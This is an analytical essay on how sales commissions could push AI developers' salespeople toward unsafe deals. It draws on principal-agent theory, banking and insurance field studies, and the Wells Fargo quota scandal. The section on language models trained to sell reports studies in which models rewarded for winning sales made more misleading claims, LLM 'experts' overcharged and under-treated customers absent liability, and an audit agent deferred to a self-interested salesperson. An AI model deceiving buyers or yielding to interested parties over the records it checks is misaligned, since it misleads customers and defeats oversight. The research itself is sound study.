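# Sales Commissions as a Safety Risk in the Selling of Powerful AI Systems

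## How powerful AI systems are sold, and where a sale can become unsafe

AI developers sell their systems in two main ways. A person or a small firm can sign up online and pay by card without speaking to a salesperson. A bank, a hospital group or a ministry more often buys through a salesperson, who finds the customer, arranges a trial, negotiates a contract and then tries to increase the customer's use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both advertise sales jobs in which part of the pay depends on results. Often that part is commission, meaning pay that rises with the sales credited to the salesperson.

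Software salespeople are commonly paid commission. This can give them a personal reason to close deals that a disinterested colleague would delay, change or refuse, and a bad deal for a powerful AI system could do damage well beyond the customer. Sales incentives have caused documented harm in retail banking and in the promotion of medicines. There is little direct evidence that commission has caused a dangerous AI deployment, so much of the argument depends on the details of how these sales work.

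### The parts of a pay plan

Base salary is the fixed part of a salesperson's income, and variable pay is the part that depends on results. According to SHRM, the professional body for human resources managers, the most common forms of variable pay are commissions and bonuses, and stock options are a way to keep high performers. Employers often advertise "on-target earnings", which is the base salary plus the commission or bonus a salesperson earns by exactly meeting the target.

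A quota is the amount a salesperson is expected to sell in a period. Many commission plans also have a threshold, the sales level below which the company pays no commission, and an accelerator, a higher commission rate that applies once sales pass the quota or some other mark. A team bonus depends on the group's total sales. Equity, meaning shares or options in the employer, gains value with the company as a whole and is only loosely tied to any one deal.

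An invented plan shows how the parts fit together. A salesperson has a base salary of $150,000 and a yearly quota of $3 million. She earns nothing on her sales until they reach a threshold of $1.5 million, at which point she receives 5% of everything sold so far. Above the quota the rate doubles to 10%. If her regional team meets its own target, each member gets $15,000. Her on-target earnings are therefore $315,000, and without the team bonus her pay looks like this:

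| Sales credited in the year | Commission | Salary plus commission |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 million | $0 | $150,000 |
| $1.5 million | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| $3 million | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| $4 million | $250,000 | $400,000 |

A $1 million contract earns a salesperson $50,000 if it takes her total sales from $2 million to $3 million, and $100,000 if it takes them from $3 million to $4 million. If her total is $1.4 million in late December, a sale of only $100,000 earns her $75,000. The customer and the risks could be identical in all three cases. Formal models and field studies of commission examine how strongly people respond to such jumps.

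Commission plans also differ in what counts as a sale. Some credit the contract's full value when the customer signs. Usage-based commission depends on how much the customer then uses, which suits AI because many business customers pay by the amount of text or code the model processes. OpenAI's job posting *Account Director, Large Enterprise* offers commission on top of salary and equity. The salesperson has a "consumption revenue target" and must turn signed agreements into "production usage and sustained growth". Under such a target, the salesperson gets no credit for a contract the customer never uses, and continues to benefit from higher usage long after the customer signs.

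### From first contact to expansion

The two companies' job postings are enough to reconstruct fairly well how a large sale works. But they describe duties, and give little idea of who prevails when a salesperson and a reviewer disagree.

A sale begins with a lead, or possible customer. The salesperson largely decides which leads to pursue, and she may have to create the demand. OpenAI, for example, wants salespeople who have sold to customers with no defined project and no budget for one. At this stage she helps executives decide what they want AI for. She is often the only person on the selling side who has heard what they hope to do with it, including plans that are never written down.

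The next step is a pilot, a trial on a small part of the customer's work. Solutions engineers, the technical staff who support a sale, help set it up, and the customer's technical team judges the results. The salesperson still runs the process. In OpenAI's *Account Director, Tech* role, she leads it from "initial discovery and technical evaluation" to deployment and expansion. The company measures her success by revenue growth, adoption and executive relationships, and by whether she helps customers deploy "successfully and responsibly". She and the engineers know which tasks failed in the pilot and which ones nobody tried, but the executive who signs the contract may see only a summary.

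Negotiation brings in more people. For high-value and first-of-kind deals, OpenAI embeds strategists with the account team to help structure the deal and make the case for it. Unusual prices and terms go to a deal desk, a team that reviews contracts outside the standard limits. OpenAI's *Deal Desk Regional Lead, APAC* places this work in the finance department and includes responsibility for approval rules and for balancing growth and "deal velocity" against compliance. Anthropic's *Finance & Strategy, Deal Desk Manager* has the equivalent team review large non-standard deals and serve as the link between sales, finance, legal and compliance staff. A deal desk is a sales gate, a check that a deal must pass, run by someone other than the seller. But most of its listed work concerns pricing, payment terms and accounting, and a dangerous deal can pass all of those checks. Other staff handle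 safety terms. Under Anthropic's *External Policy & Partnerships Manager, Safeguards*, a member of the safeguards staff supports negotiations over these terms alongside the sales and legal teams.

Someone must also decide whether the customer may have the product at all. Anthropic gives the hard cases to its safeguards department, so the sales team doesn't decide them. The analyst described in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) is responsible for access policy on geographic restrictions and resellers. The analyst works from evidence of identity and what the customer declares, but the salesperson may have learned in conversation who will really use the system.

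The customer and the developer then agree how the model will be used and configured, and this is the stage where sales and safety are most closely connected. By default, OpenAI logs what business customers send to its models and what the models return, and keeps these logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Eligible customers can have their content excluded if OpenAI approves, but they then become responsible for making their users follow the rules. Customers must ask the sales team whether they qualify. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets every customer adjust the strictness of its content filters but requires approval to switch them partly or fully off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply for that approval, or for modified monitoring, under which Microsoft staff no longer review the customer's flagged content.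 Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* role likewise includes running "exemption processes for enterprise customers" whose legitimate work sets off the safety filters.

There are good reasons for such exceptions. A hospital may be unable to let a supplier keep patient records, and a security firm has to study malicious code. None of the three companies states that a salesperson grants the exception, but she is well placed to influence the decision. She knows the customer, may be the one who explains why it needs the change, and knows whether the deal depends on the decision.

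Deployment turns the contract into a working system. When OpenAI's own staff install the system, its *Professional Services Commercial Lead* drafts the statement of work, collects approvals from several departments and looks for unclear scope and "infeasible commitments" before signature. The customer decides how many of its employees will supervise the system, and the salesperson may know that the number is too low. During expansion, the next step, the salesperson tries to spread a successful use to other teams and countries. This step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets because the customer has already passed the developer's checks and signed a contract. A new and riskier use can therefore begin as a mere increase in volume, and the salesperson may be the first person at the developer to hear of it.

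### Five kinds of unsuitable sale

A sale is unsuitable if the seller's own rules, or a fair account of the product's limits, would rule out the customer, the use or the settings. This can happen in five main ways, and a single deal can combine several of them.

A sale can go to the wrong customer. Suppose a reseller in a permitted country orders far more capacity than its known clients could use. On a call, the reseller's manager mentions to the salesperson that most of the capacity will go to a firm in a country the developer does not serve. The forms name only the reseller, and the salesperson does not correct them.

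Even a reputable customer may want to use the system for something it can't do safely. A county might buy a general-purpose model to rank emergency calls by urgency, for example. If the model ranks 98 calls in 100 correctly and the county receives 1,000 a day, it misranks 20 calls daily. The same error rate would hardly matter for sorting marketing emails, so a buyer can learn little from a single accuracy figure about whether a use is safe.

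A sale can also become unsafe when the salesperson overstates a system's abilities or hides its limits, even without an outright lie. In a hypothetical case, an insurer pilots a system on typed letters and gets excellent results. The salesperson knows from her engineers that the system reads handwriting badly and that a third of the insurer's post is handwritten. She presents the accurate pilot figures but doesn't mention the handwriting problem.

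A seller can also weaken safeguards or widen permissions to win a deal, and the pressure to do so is on public record. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, a permission that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order for the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic did not make the sale on those terms, and nothing in the account involves a salesperson's commission. The dispute is evidence of how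 hard a large customer can push and what a seller may lose by refusing.

Sales pressure on safeguards is usually subtle. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks become visible only across many interactions, while the safety systems it used for customers who allow no data retention examined each interaction separately. It also noted that some recent deployments of leading models had required customers to accept retention, which many organisations could not reconcile with their obligations. OpenAI previewed automated monitoring across interactions that hides the content from its staff and would let it keep offering zero retention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to data-retention issues with its Fable model, and also to unpopular models and a strong rival. This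 is one commentator's reading, but if he is even partly right, a safeguard can cost a developer sales, and a salesperson on commission would lose income as a result.

Finally, a customer can expand its use of a system faster than it expands supervision. Take a hypothetical benefits agency with ten reviewers, each able to check 40 decisions a day. At launch the system handles 400 decisions a day, and the reviewers check all of them. The salesperson, who earns commission on usage, then persuades the agency to extend the system to all regions within the quarter. The model is no worse than it was at launch, but it now handles 6,000 decisions a day, and the reviewers see fewer than 7% of them.

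These five kinds overlap only partly with mis-selling, which means misleading the customer or selling a product that does not suit the customer's needs. The insurer in the handwriting example was misled and will probably find out. But the reseller got what it wanted, and so does a customer that talks a developer into removing a safeguard, so a company that relies on complaints to find its bad sales will miss those sales.

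In most of the examples, the people harmed are outsiders to the deal: the caller whose heart attack the model ranks as minor, or the claimant who loses a benefit. They took no part in the purchase, cannot inspect the contract and may never learn that an AI system was involved. Buyer and seller can both be satisfied with a deal that harms these people, so the customer's caution protects them only weakly. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged such wider harm in the filing for its stock market listing, warning that criminals could use its models to create malware and attack infrastructure, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

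### The salesperson's incentive and the company's

A developer that abolished commission would still want revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who pay according to use. Many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic, meanwhile, had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that whether or not customers keep buying. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors. It has been moving large customers towards multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend, which makes its income more secure. These contracts may also give customers a reason to deploy quickly, so that they use what they have already agreed to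 pay for.

Companies pass their sales goals on to individual salespeople through quotas. Reuters' *Microsoft lowers AI software sales quota as customers resist new products* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that several Microsoft divisions had lowered growth targets for certain AI products after many sales staff missed them. Fewer than 20% of salespeople in one US unit had met a 50% growth target, according to the report as described in The Decoder's *Microsoft pushes back on report claiming it cut AI sales targets*. Microsoft replied that it had not changed its overall targets and that the report had confused growth with quotas. Whichever account is right, a growth target set far above what customers want to buy puts pressure on salespeople even if their commission rate is modest.

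A salesperson's incentives can also conflict with her employer's. She collects her commission within months and may have left the company before any harm appears, whereas the company still has to face the lawsuits and the regulator. It will therefore sometimes want to refuse a deal that she wants to close. Her private knowledge matters most in those cases, because she gains by keeping quiet about the handwriting or the reseller's client abroad, at her employer's expense. Better-designed pay can reduce this conflict, but it does much less when the company knows the facts and wants the sale anyway, or when its product policy is to offer every large customer looser monitoring.

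Restraint at that level has to come from the board, the law or the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct" and against its stated public purpose. The directors must therefore consider outsiders' interests, but they still decide how much weight to give them. Ending commission would not make the sales force indifferent to growth either, because a salesperson on a flat salary who holds shares in the company still gains when its revenue rises, and still has a manager with a target to meet.

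## What commission does to a seller's choices: theory and measured effects

A salesperson at an AI developer has two jobs. One is to find customers and close deals, and her employer can count the results in dollars every quarter. The other is to notice when a customer has plans that the product cannot safely support, and to warn a colleague or turn the deal down. Her employer can rarely measure this second job, because a bad deal she refused looks the same in the sales figures as a deal she never found. Economists have analysed jobs like this since the early 1990s, and field studies in software, banking and insurance show how sellers respond to their pay. Those studies did not involve AI, so they are evidence about how sellers behave but do not measure how much harm an AI sale could do.

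### Paying for the task that is easy to count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure. Their first example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has good measures of output and the worker responds strongly to incentives, so the critics could be right.

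In a two-task version of their model, the worker's pay is

salary + (rate 1 × measured result of task 1) + (rate 2 × measured result of task 2)

The employer sets the pay rate for each task to maximize the value of the work minus the worker's cost of effort and the extra pay she needs for accepting an uncertain income. The key assumption is that her cost depends only on her total effort, not on how she divides it between tasks, so she shifts effort towards whichever task pays more for the next hour. If the employer can't measure task 2, the rate for task 2 is zero, and raising the rate for task 1 pulls effort out of task 2. The only way to protect task 2 through pay is to keep the rate for task 1 low. So the harder it is to measure a salesperson's care, the weaker her commission should be, at least if the employer depends on that care.

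This argument applies even to honest salespeople. A salesperson with a free afternoon can call another prospect or ask an existing one awkward questions about how it will supervise the system. The call can earn her a commission, but the questions earn her nothing and might lose her the deal.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered remedies other than weaker incentive pay. An employer can give measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and unmeasurable tasks to another, on a fixed wage. It can also restrict what the worker may do, since rules can replace incentives where performance is hard to assess. A sales gate run by salaried staff uses both remedies. But splitting the jobs does not by itself give the reviewer what only the salesperson knows about the customer.

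### Finding customers and advising them

Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Misselling through Agents*, applied this reasoning to sales. In their model, a firm hires an agent to find a customer, which takes effort and may fail, and then to advise that customer whether to buy. The agent privately judges whether the product is suitable. The firm sees neither her effort nor her judgment. It sees whether she made a sale and sometimes learns later, perhaps through a complaint, that the sale was unsuitable. The firm does best to pay her a salary if she sells nothing and a salary plus commission if she makes a sale and it doesn't learn that the sale was unsuitable. If it does, she gets nothing, which is a severe form of clawback.

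When a salesperson sells nothing, the firm can't tell whether she failed to look for customers or found one and rightly advised against buying. So it cannot reward honest refusals without also rewarding idleness.

An example with invented numbers, using the simplest version of the model, shows how much a firm must pay for honest selling. Suppose that each search for a customer takes effort the agent values at $1,000, half of her searches find one, and the product suits 40% of the customers she finds. Only one search in five then leads to a suitable sale, so the commission must be at least $5,000 to make searching worthwhile. But if the firm detects only 20% of unsuitable sales, she gains by selling to everyone she finds unless she also has a $20,000 salary to lose. If customers become twice as hard to find, the minimum commission and the salary both double. With customers as easy to find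 as before, a $5,000 salary would be enough if the firm detected half of unsuitable sales.

A firm therefore has to pay for honest advice from a commissioned agent, and Inderst and Ottaviani found that a profit-seeking firm pays for too little of it. At the standard it chooses, the firm loses money on the least suitable customers it sells to, but a stricter standard would cost even more in pay. An owner who did her own selling would set a stricter standard. In this account of mis-selling, unlike the usual one of a rogue salesperson, the employer knows roughly what its pay plan will produce and accepts it.

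### A seller's cut-off

A simplified calculation shows the decision from the seller's side. She believes that the product suits the customer with probability *q*. A sale earns her commission *b*. If the product turns out to be unsuitable, she suffers a penalty *F* with probability *r*; the penalty could be lost pay, a lost job or a damaged reputation. Her expected gain from selling is

*b* − (1 − *q*) × *r* × *F*

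She sells when this is zero or more, which means when

*q* ≥ 1 − *b*/(*rF*)

Let *F* be $50,000.

| Commission (*b*) | Chance of penalty (*r*) | Expected penalty for an unsuitable sale (*rF*) | Lowest *q* at which she sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.2 | $10,000 | 0.9 |
| $5,000 | 0.2 | $10,000 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | 0.2 | $10,000 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 0.1 | $5,000 | 0 |

With a $5,000 commission, she sells only if there is at least a 50% chance that the product suits the customer, but with $10,000 she sells even if she is certain that it doesn't. The formula rearranges Inderst and Ottaviani's condition, with *F* as the salary and commission she forfeits and *r* as the chance of detection. In their version, a higher commission also gives her more to lose, which slightly weakens the effect. Doubling the commission would raise *F* to $55,000 and lower the cut-off to 0.09 instead of zero.

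An accelerator can move the cut-off this far within a few weeks. Under the invented pay plan described earlier, a $100,000 contract earns the salesperson $5,000 when her sales are between the threshold and the quota, and $10,000 once they pass the quota. By this calculation, no amount of doubt about the customer would stop her from making a $100,000 sale that carries her over the threshold and earns her $75,000.

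The last row of the table shows that halving *r* has the same effect as doubling *b*, since only the ratio of commission to expected penalty matters. A company that halves its monitoring of deals may therefore change its salespeople's behaviour as much as if it had doubled their commission. In AI sales *r* is probably low, because the harm often falls on outsiders and may appear only after the salesperson has left.

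A seller's manager may not be much of a check either. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied pay data from 244 firms whose sales managers had their own quotas. He estimated that the managers' interest in meeting these quotas explained 13–15% of the cases in which they kept poor performers or adjusted their targets. He did not measure misconduct, but a manager who bends personnel decisions to meet a quota may also be unreliable in judging a deal that would help meet it.

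The seller's cut-off also depends on the damage an unsuitable sale does to outsiders only through *r* and *F*. Suppose a suitable deployment brings $100,000 of benefit and an unsuitable one does $1 million of damage to outsiders. The sale is worthwhile on balance only if *q* is at least 0.91. With the original penalty and chance of detection, the seller would have that cut-off if her commission were about $900. If the possible damage were $10 million, the right cut-off would rise to 0.99, but hers would not change.

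Real sellers have scruples. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) includes a professional code and concern for the customer, along with liability and reputation, among the things that can deter an adviser from making an unsuitable sale. If a bad sale would trouble the salesperson as much as losing $10,000, whether or not anyone found out, a $10,000 commission would lower her cut-off only to 0.5. The calculation predicts the direction in which commission pushes sellers, but how far it pushes them depends on things that aren't recorded in any pay plan.

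### Wary and naive buyers

Buyers can discipline sellers if they understand how the sellers are paid. *Misselling through Agents* models customers who do not see the agent's pay but guess it correctly. They expect some bad advice and will pay less for the product, so the firm bears part of the cost of its own sales incentives. If the firm can credibly disclose the pay, it gains more from raising its standard of advice, since customers who see a weaker commission trust the advice and accept a higher price. But Inderst and Ottaviani doubted that voluntary disclosure would convince anyone, because a firm could reveal one pay plan and add less visible rewards.

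Naive buyers take advice at face value. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *How (not) to Pay for Advice*, compared the two groups by letting an adviser choose between a premium product and a basic one, or no purchase at all. The adviser recommends the premium product when the probability that it suits the customer is at least

½ − (extra commission on the premium product) ÷ (2 × the adviser's cost of a bad match)

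When commissions are equal, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If a bad match costs the adviser $10,000 and the premium product pays $4,000 more in commission, the adviser will recommend the premium product even if there is a 70% chance it is the wrong one.

A naive customer still believes the cut-off is one half, and so underestimates how often the adviser will recommend the expensive product. The seller profits most by charging nothing for advice, raising the product's price and paying the adviser out of the difference. The customer thinks the advice is free and ends up worse off than with no advice. A cap or ban on commission helps these customers, and so would a general warning that made them wary.

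Banning commission can make advice worse when customers are wary. The quality of advice depends on the adviser's effort to understand the customer as well as on bias, and Inderst and Ottaviani found that a modest commission can increase that effort. Suppose the premium product suits 40% of customers. An unbiased adviser who knows nothing more will recommend the basic product, and a little research will seldom change that recommendation. In the example above, an extra commission of $2,000 moves the cut-off to 0.4, where almost any new fact would settle the choice, so research is most valuable to the adviser at that point. A larger commission reduces the effort again, and once the cut-off reaches zero the adviser has no reason to learn anything. British regulators later used disclosure, limits and bans to control commission on some financial products.

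AI buyers probably include both wary and naive ones. A bank whose engineers run their own tests has reason to be wary, but a county office buying its first AI system may not know what to ask. In *Financial Advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani noted that buyers may be naive when an industry changes quickly, because they have not had time to adjust their expectations, and this describes AI well. However, even a wary buyer protects its own interests, not those of outsiders.

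### What happened when pay changed

The closest evidence to AI sales comes from business software. Kwak, who worked at two enterprise software companies, writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) that salespeople care about the commission plan more than anything else, except perhaps how sales territories are divided. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Larkin measured the effects of an accelerating commission, in which the rate rises with sales, at a leading vendor. Salespeople timed their deals to earn the higher rates, and agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close. These discounts cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

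Larkin did not assign pay at random. Customers who buy in a busy quarter could differ from other customers, perhaps because they have learned to wait for a bargain, though Larkin found that deliberate price discrimination by the vendor did not explain the pattern. The study is good evidence that salespeople will cut prices at their employer's expense to reach a higher commission rate. Larkin did not measure whether the software suited the customers. Salespeople who concede on price might also concede on safety terms if they had the same influence over them, but that is an inference. Sellers can also invent sales, as staff at the US bank Wells Fargo did when they opened accounts without customers' permission.

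Bank lending provides better evidence on suitability, because an unsuitable loan often ends in default, which the bank records. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) studies a large bank that began to pay some of its small-business loan officers by the volume they lent, while others stayed on fixed salaries. The officers on volume pay made 31% more loans, and their average loan was 15% larger. Their default rate rose by 24%. The larger number of loans and the higher default rate together imply about 62% more bad loans.

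The approved loans looked no riskier on paper than before, but the officers relied less on "soft" information, meaning what they learned about a borrower that does not fit in a form, and more on "hard" information, such as recorded financial figures. The bank's model for predicting default stopped working. This may be the most important result here for AI developers, because a reviewer who relies on forms that salespeople complete could see no change in the applications even though the customers had become riskier.

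The bank's officers whose pay did not change provide a comparison, so a general change in the economy is an unlikely explanation. This is the strongest field evidence that volume pay caused worse decisions, though the exact numbers are less certain. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2012) put the increases in both the number and the size of loans at 19%. The 2014 paper of the same title put the rise in defaults at 28%. It also found that bad loans were more common among those made at the end of the month, as one would expect if officers were hurrying to reach a total. However, the evidence comes from one bank, and a default mostly hurts the lender, which therefore has a strong reason to look for it.

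Pay can also change how an expert assesses a case. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) reports randomised experiments that compared three pay schemes for commercial loan officers in an emerging market. The first rewarded officers for making loans, and the second rewarded them for loans that performed. The third rewarded performance more strongly and also penalised defaults. Under the third scheme, officers put more effort into screening and made more profitable decisions.

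Because officers on different schemes judged the same loans, differences between the borrowers cannot explain the results. In a later version of the paper, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) reported that officers under permissive incentives rated the same loans as significantly less risky. The officers were trained professionals, many with years of experience. If the effect carries over to AI, a commission may lead a salesperson to see a customer too favourably, and she may then honestly report that view to a reviewer. The experiment tested how officers judged loans but not how they found customers, so it cannot show how a whole sales force would behave.

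Delaying payment and limiting what officers could lose, both common features of pay, weakened the benefits of the strong scheme. An employer that holds commission back until it knows how a deal turned out should therefore expect the delay to weaken the incentive. Taking money back can also reduce sales. Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships in which some received bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. Sales fell by 5%, a loss of $45 million over four months, partly because the scheme encouraged gaming. These dealers had to return money for selling too little, so a clawback for improper sales might work differently.

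In the most direct test of commissioned advice, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017, *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*) sent trained visitors posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended products that paid them high commissions and were worse for the customer in every respect than an available alternative. Only 9% of agents gave suitable advice, according to Cafemutual's trade-press account of the study, *Competition, commission disclosure improve quality of advice* (2013).

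*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) also found that the agents went along with what customers already believed, even when it was wrong. Someone selling an AI system could do the same with an executive who has decided that the system needs no supervision. The study varied what the visitors said, so it could show that customers' beliefs changed the advice. But it did not vary the commission or include salaried agents for comparison, so some of the bad advice could have come from ignorance. A change in the rules offers better evidence of a financial motive. When agents had to disclose their commission on one product, they switched to recommending others that paid well and required no disclosure.

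### Language models trained to sell

AI systems now do some of the selling. They receive no commission, but a developer can train them on what wins sales, which has some of the same effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, each played by another language model and given its own biography, chose between two pitches for the same product. One method trained the models on the pitches that most customers preferred, and the other also trained them to predict the customers' comments. A separate model then checked the pitches against the product descriptions for false or misleading claims.

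| Model and training | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | +6.26 points | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | +5.93 points | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | +0.08 points | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | +0.52 points | 1.27% |

In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou also tested the pitches on real people, who preferred the one from the Llama trained on comments to the one from the untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was real.

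The evidence on deception is weaker than the paper's headline claim, which links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those two figures come from different training methods. The absolute rates stayed low, and El and Zou ran the deception check three times with varying results. The untrained Llama scored 2.54% in two of its three runs, and so did the trained version. Qwen became more deceptive while selling hardly any more, so false claims did not bring it many sales. A second experiment, which described customers by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, gives firmer support. In it, misrepresentation by Llama trained on comments rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every trained run had a higher rate than every untrained one.

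El and Zou's training rewarded each sale and did not penalize lying, so *r* in the cut-off was zero. A penalty seems to matter for machines too. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played experts who knew what treatment a customer needed. Without a liability rule, models with no stated objective and models told to pursue their own interest always intended to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price. A liability rule ended the under-treatment, and instructions to care about others also eliminated fraud.

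The effect of financial pressure is less clear. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether AI sellers misled others more when their revenue had been falling for three days. It found no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large fall or a doubling in the odds of misleading communication.

An AI system could also check a salesperson's claims. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent decided which sales leads were worth pursuing. When a salesperson with an interest in the outcome contradicted the company's records, the agent took the salesperson's word in nearly every case. If a developer automated its customer checks with such an agent, the salesperson would in effect still make the decision.

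### The case for commission

The bank that began paying its loan officers by volume did get more business. The officers attracted new applicants, and most of the extra loans presumably went to firms that repaid them. An AI developer's salespeople also find customers who benefit from the product but might not have looked for it, such as a hospital that could save its staff hours of paperwork. If most sales are suitable, weaker selling hurts those customers as well as the developer.

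Commission can also help with recruitment. A company often can't tell in an interview who will sell well, but a person who expects to sell a lot has more reason to accept a job with high commission. The drawback is that salespeople with few scruples have the most reason to apply, because they close deals that careful colleagues refuse and so earn more under the same plan.

A better argument for commission is that a flat salary can make sellers too cautious. When *b* is zero, the cut-off in the formula becomes one. The salesperson gains nothing from a good deal and might suffer for a bad one, so she sells only when she is certain. No employer could run a business that way, and customers with safe and valuable uses would go without. A small reward for selling avoids this, as does a reward for good decisions whether or not they lead to a sale. In *Misselling through Agents*, a stricter standard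 requires a higher commission, because the agent turns away more of the customers she finds and must earn more from each sale. Her salary has to rise even faster to keep her honest. *Misselling (financial) products* shows that when the employer can pay only commission, a higher standard again goes with higher commission, but only up to a limit, beyond which the firm can no longer enforce the standard through pay.

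The loan-officer experiments suggest tying commission to how deals turn out. This is harder in AI sales because a bank learns which loans default, but an AI developer may never hear that a customer using its system wrongly refused a benefit claim. Usage-based commission only partly rewards good outcomes, since customers tend to stop using a product that fails them but may keep using one that fails other people.

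Heider and Inderst (2012) modelled banks whose loan officers must both find borrowers and pass on what they learn about them. As competition grows, finding borrowers matters more, and banks lower their lending standards. Some stop using this soft information, approve loans on recorded figures alone and turn their loan officers into salespeople on steep volume-based pay. In the model, this is each bank's best response to its rivals. By the same logic, an AI developer that weakened its commission alone could lose business to competitors that kept theirs.

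## Wells Fargo: sales quotas and the controls that did not stop them

For at least 14 years, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, opened accounts and ordered cards for customers who had not asked for them. Most did it to meet sales quotas. Many of the bank's risk officers, lawyers, auditors and investigators knew about the problem long before the bank abolished the quotas in October 2016.

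Most of the evidence is in two documents, neither from a neutral party. Wells Fargo's independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) after their lawyers held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were partly judging their own conduct and had reason to blame the managers below them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, set out its case against five former executives in its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (January 2020). The notice's strongest passages are sworn testimony from the bank's former officers, but the rest is one side's allegations.

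### Quotas that half the regions could not meet

The misconduct took place in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Carrie Tolstedt managed the branch network from 2002 and the whole division from 2007. Her strategy was cross-selling, or persuading customers with one product, such as a checking account, to add a savings account, a credit card or a loan. The bank published the average number of products per household and wanted to reach eight, under the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight".

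Tolstedt and her head of finance, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for each year's sales plan, which they passed down to regions, branches and individual bankers. They expected many of these to miss the plan. People in the division spoke of "50/50 plans" because only half the regions were likely to meet them, and the OCC quoted a 2003 email in which Tolstedt put the chance of beating that year's plan at 35%.

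Wells Fargo based each new quota on the previous year's sales, and between 2004 and 2012 the quota almost always rose by more than 10%. At 10% a year, a quota doubles in just over seven years. The previous year's sales included many accounts that nobody used, so regional managers complained that they had to open even more useless accounts to beat the old total.

Managers could track each banker's sales daily. Reports called "Motivators" ranked districts, and in some regions managers telephoned branches several times a day. Every January a campaign raised the daily targets. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines and made each manager run between them to a whiteboard and report their sales.

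Bankers who met minimum sales and profit levels could earn variable pay. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker could earn $250 for the quarter by making about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for 11 a day and $800 for 13. These payments were in effect a commission. District managers also had quotas, and sales made up a third of the requirements for their variable pay.

Bankers who sold too little risked their jobs. According to the OCC, the bank dismissed about 8,520 employees for poor sales performance between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016. One branch manager received a formal warning after her branch reached 98% of its quota in one quarter and 90% in the next.

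### How staff met the numbers

The simplest method was to open an account for an existing customer without asking. The bank's computers did not require proof of consent. Some employees told customers that a product was available only as part of a package, and others held back accounts opened in December so they would count in January. Relatives' accounts also helped employees meet their quotas. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

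The practice was common enough to spoil a police operation. In 2013 the bank's head of security described setting up a few undercover accounts for fictitious customers to help law enforcement. Within 24 hours, two employees had ordered debit cards for these customers and falsely recorded conversations with them.

The bank tried to protect quality by measuring it, and employees learned to fake the measurements. The bank tracked the share of new accounts that customers had funded. At one point a banker received credit for a new account only if it contained $100, so some bankers moved a customer's money into the new account and back again, or briefly deposited their own. The bank called this "simulated funding". It also surveyed customers by telephone, and some employees replaced the numbers of customers who might give a poor score. One branch lost at least 192 phone numbers this way. Holmstrom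 and Milgrom's problem of the unmeasured task is therefore hard to solve with a crude measure of that task, particularly if employees can alter the data.

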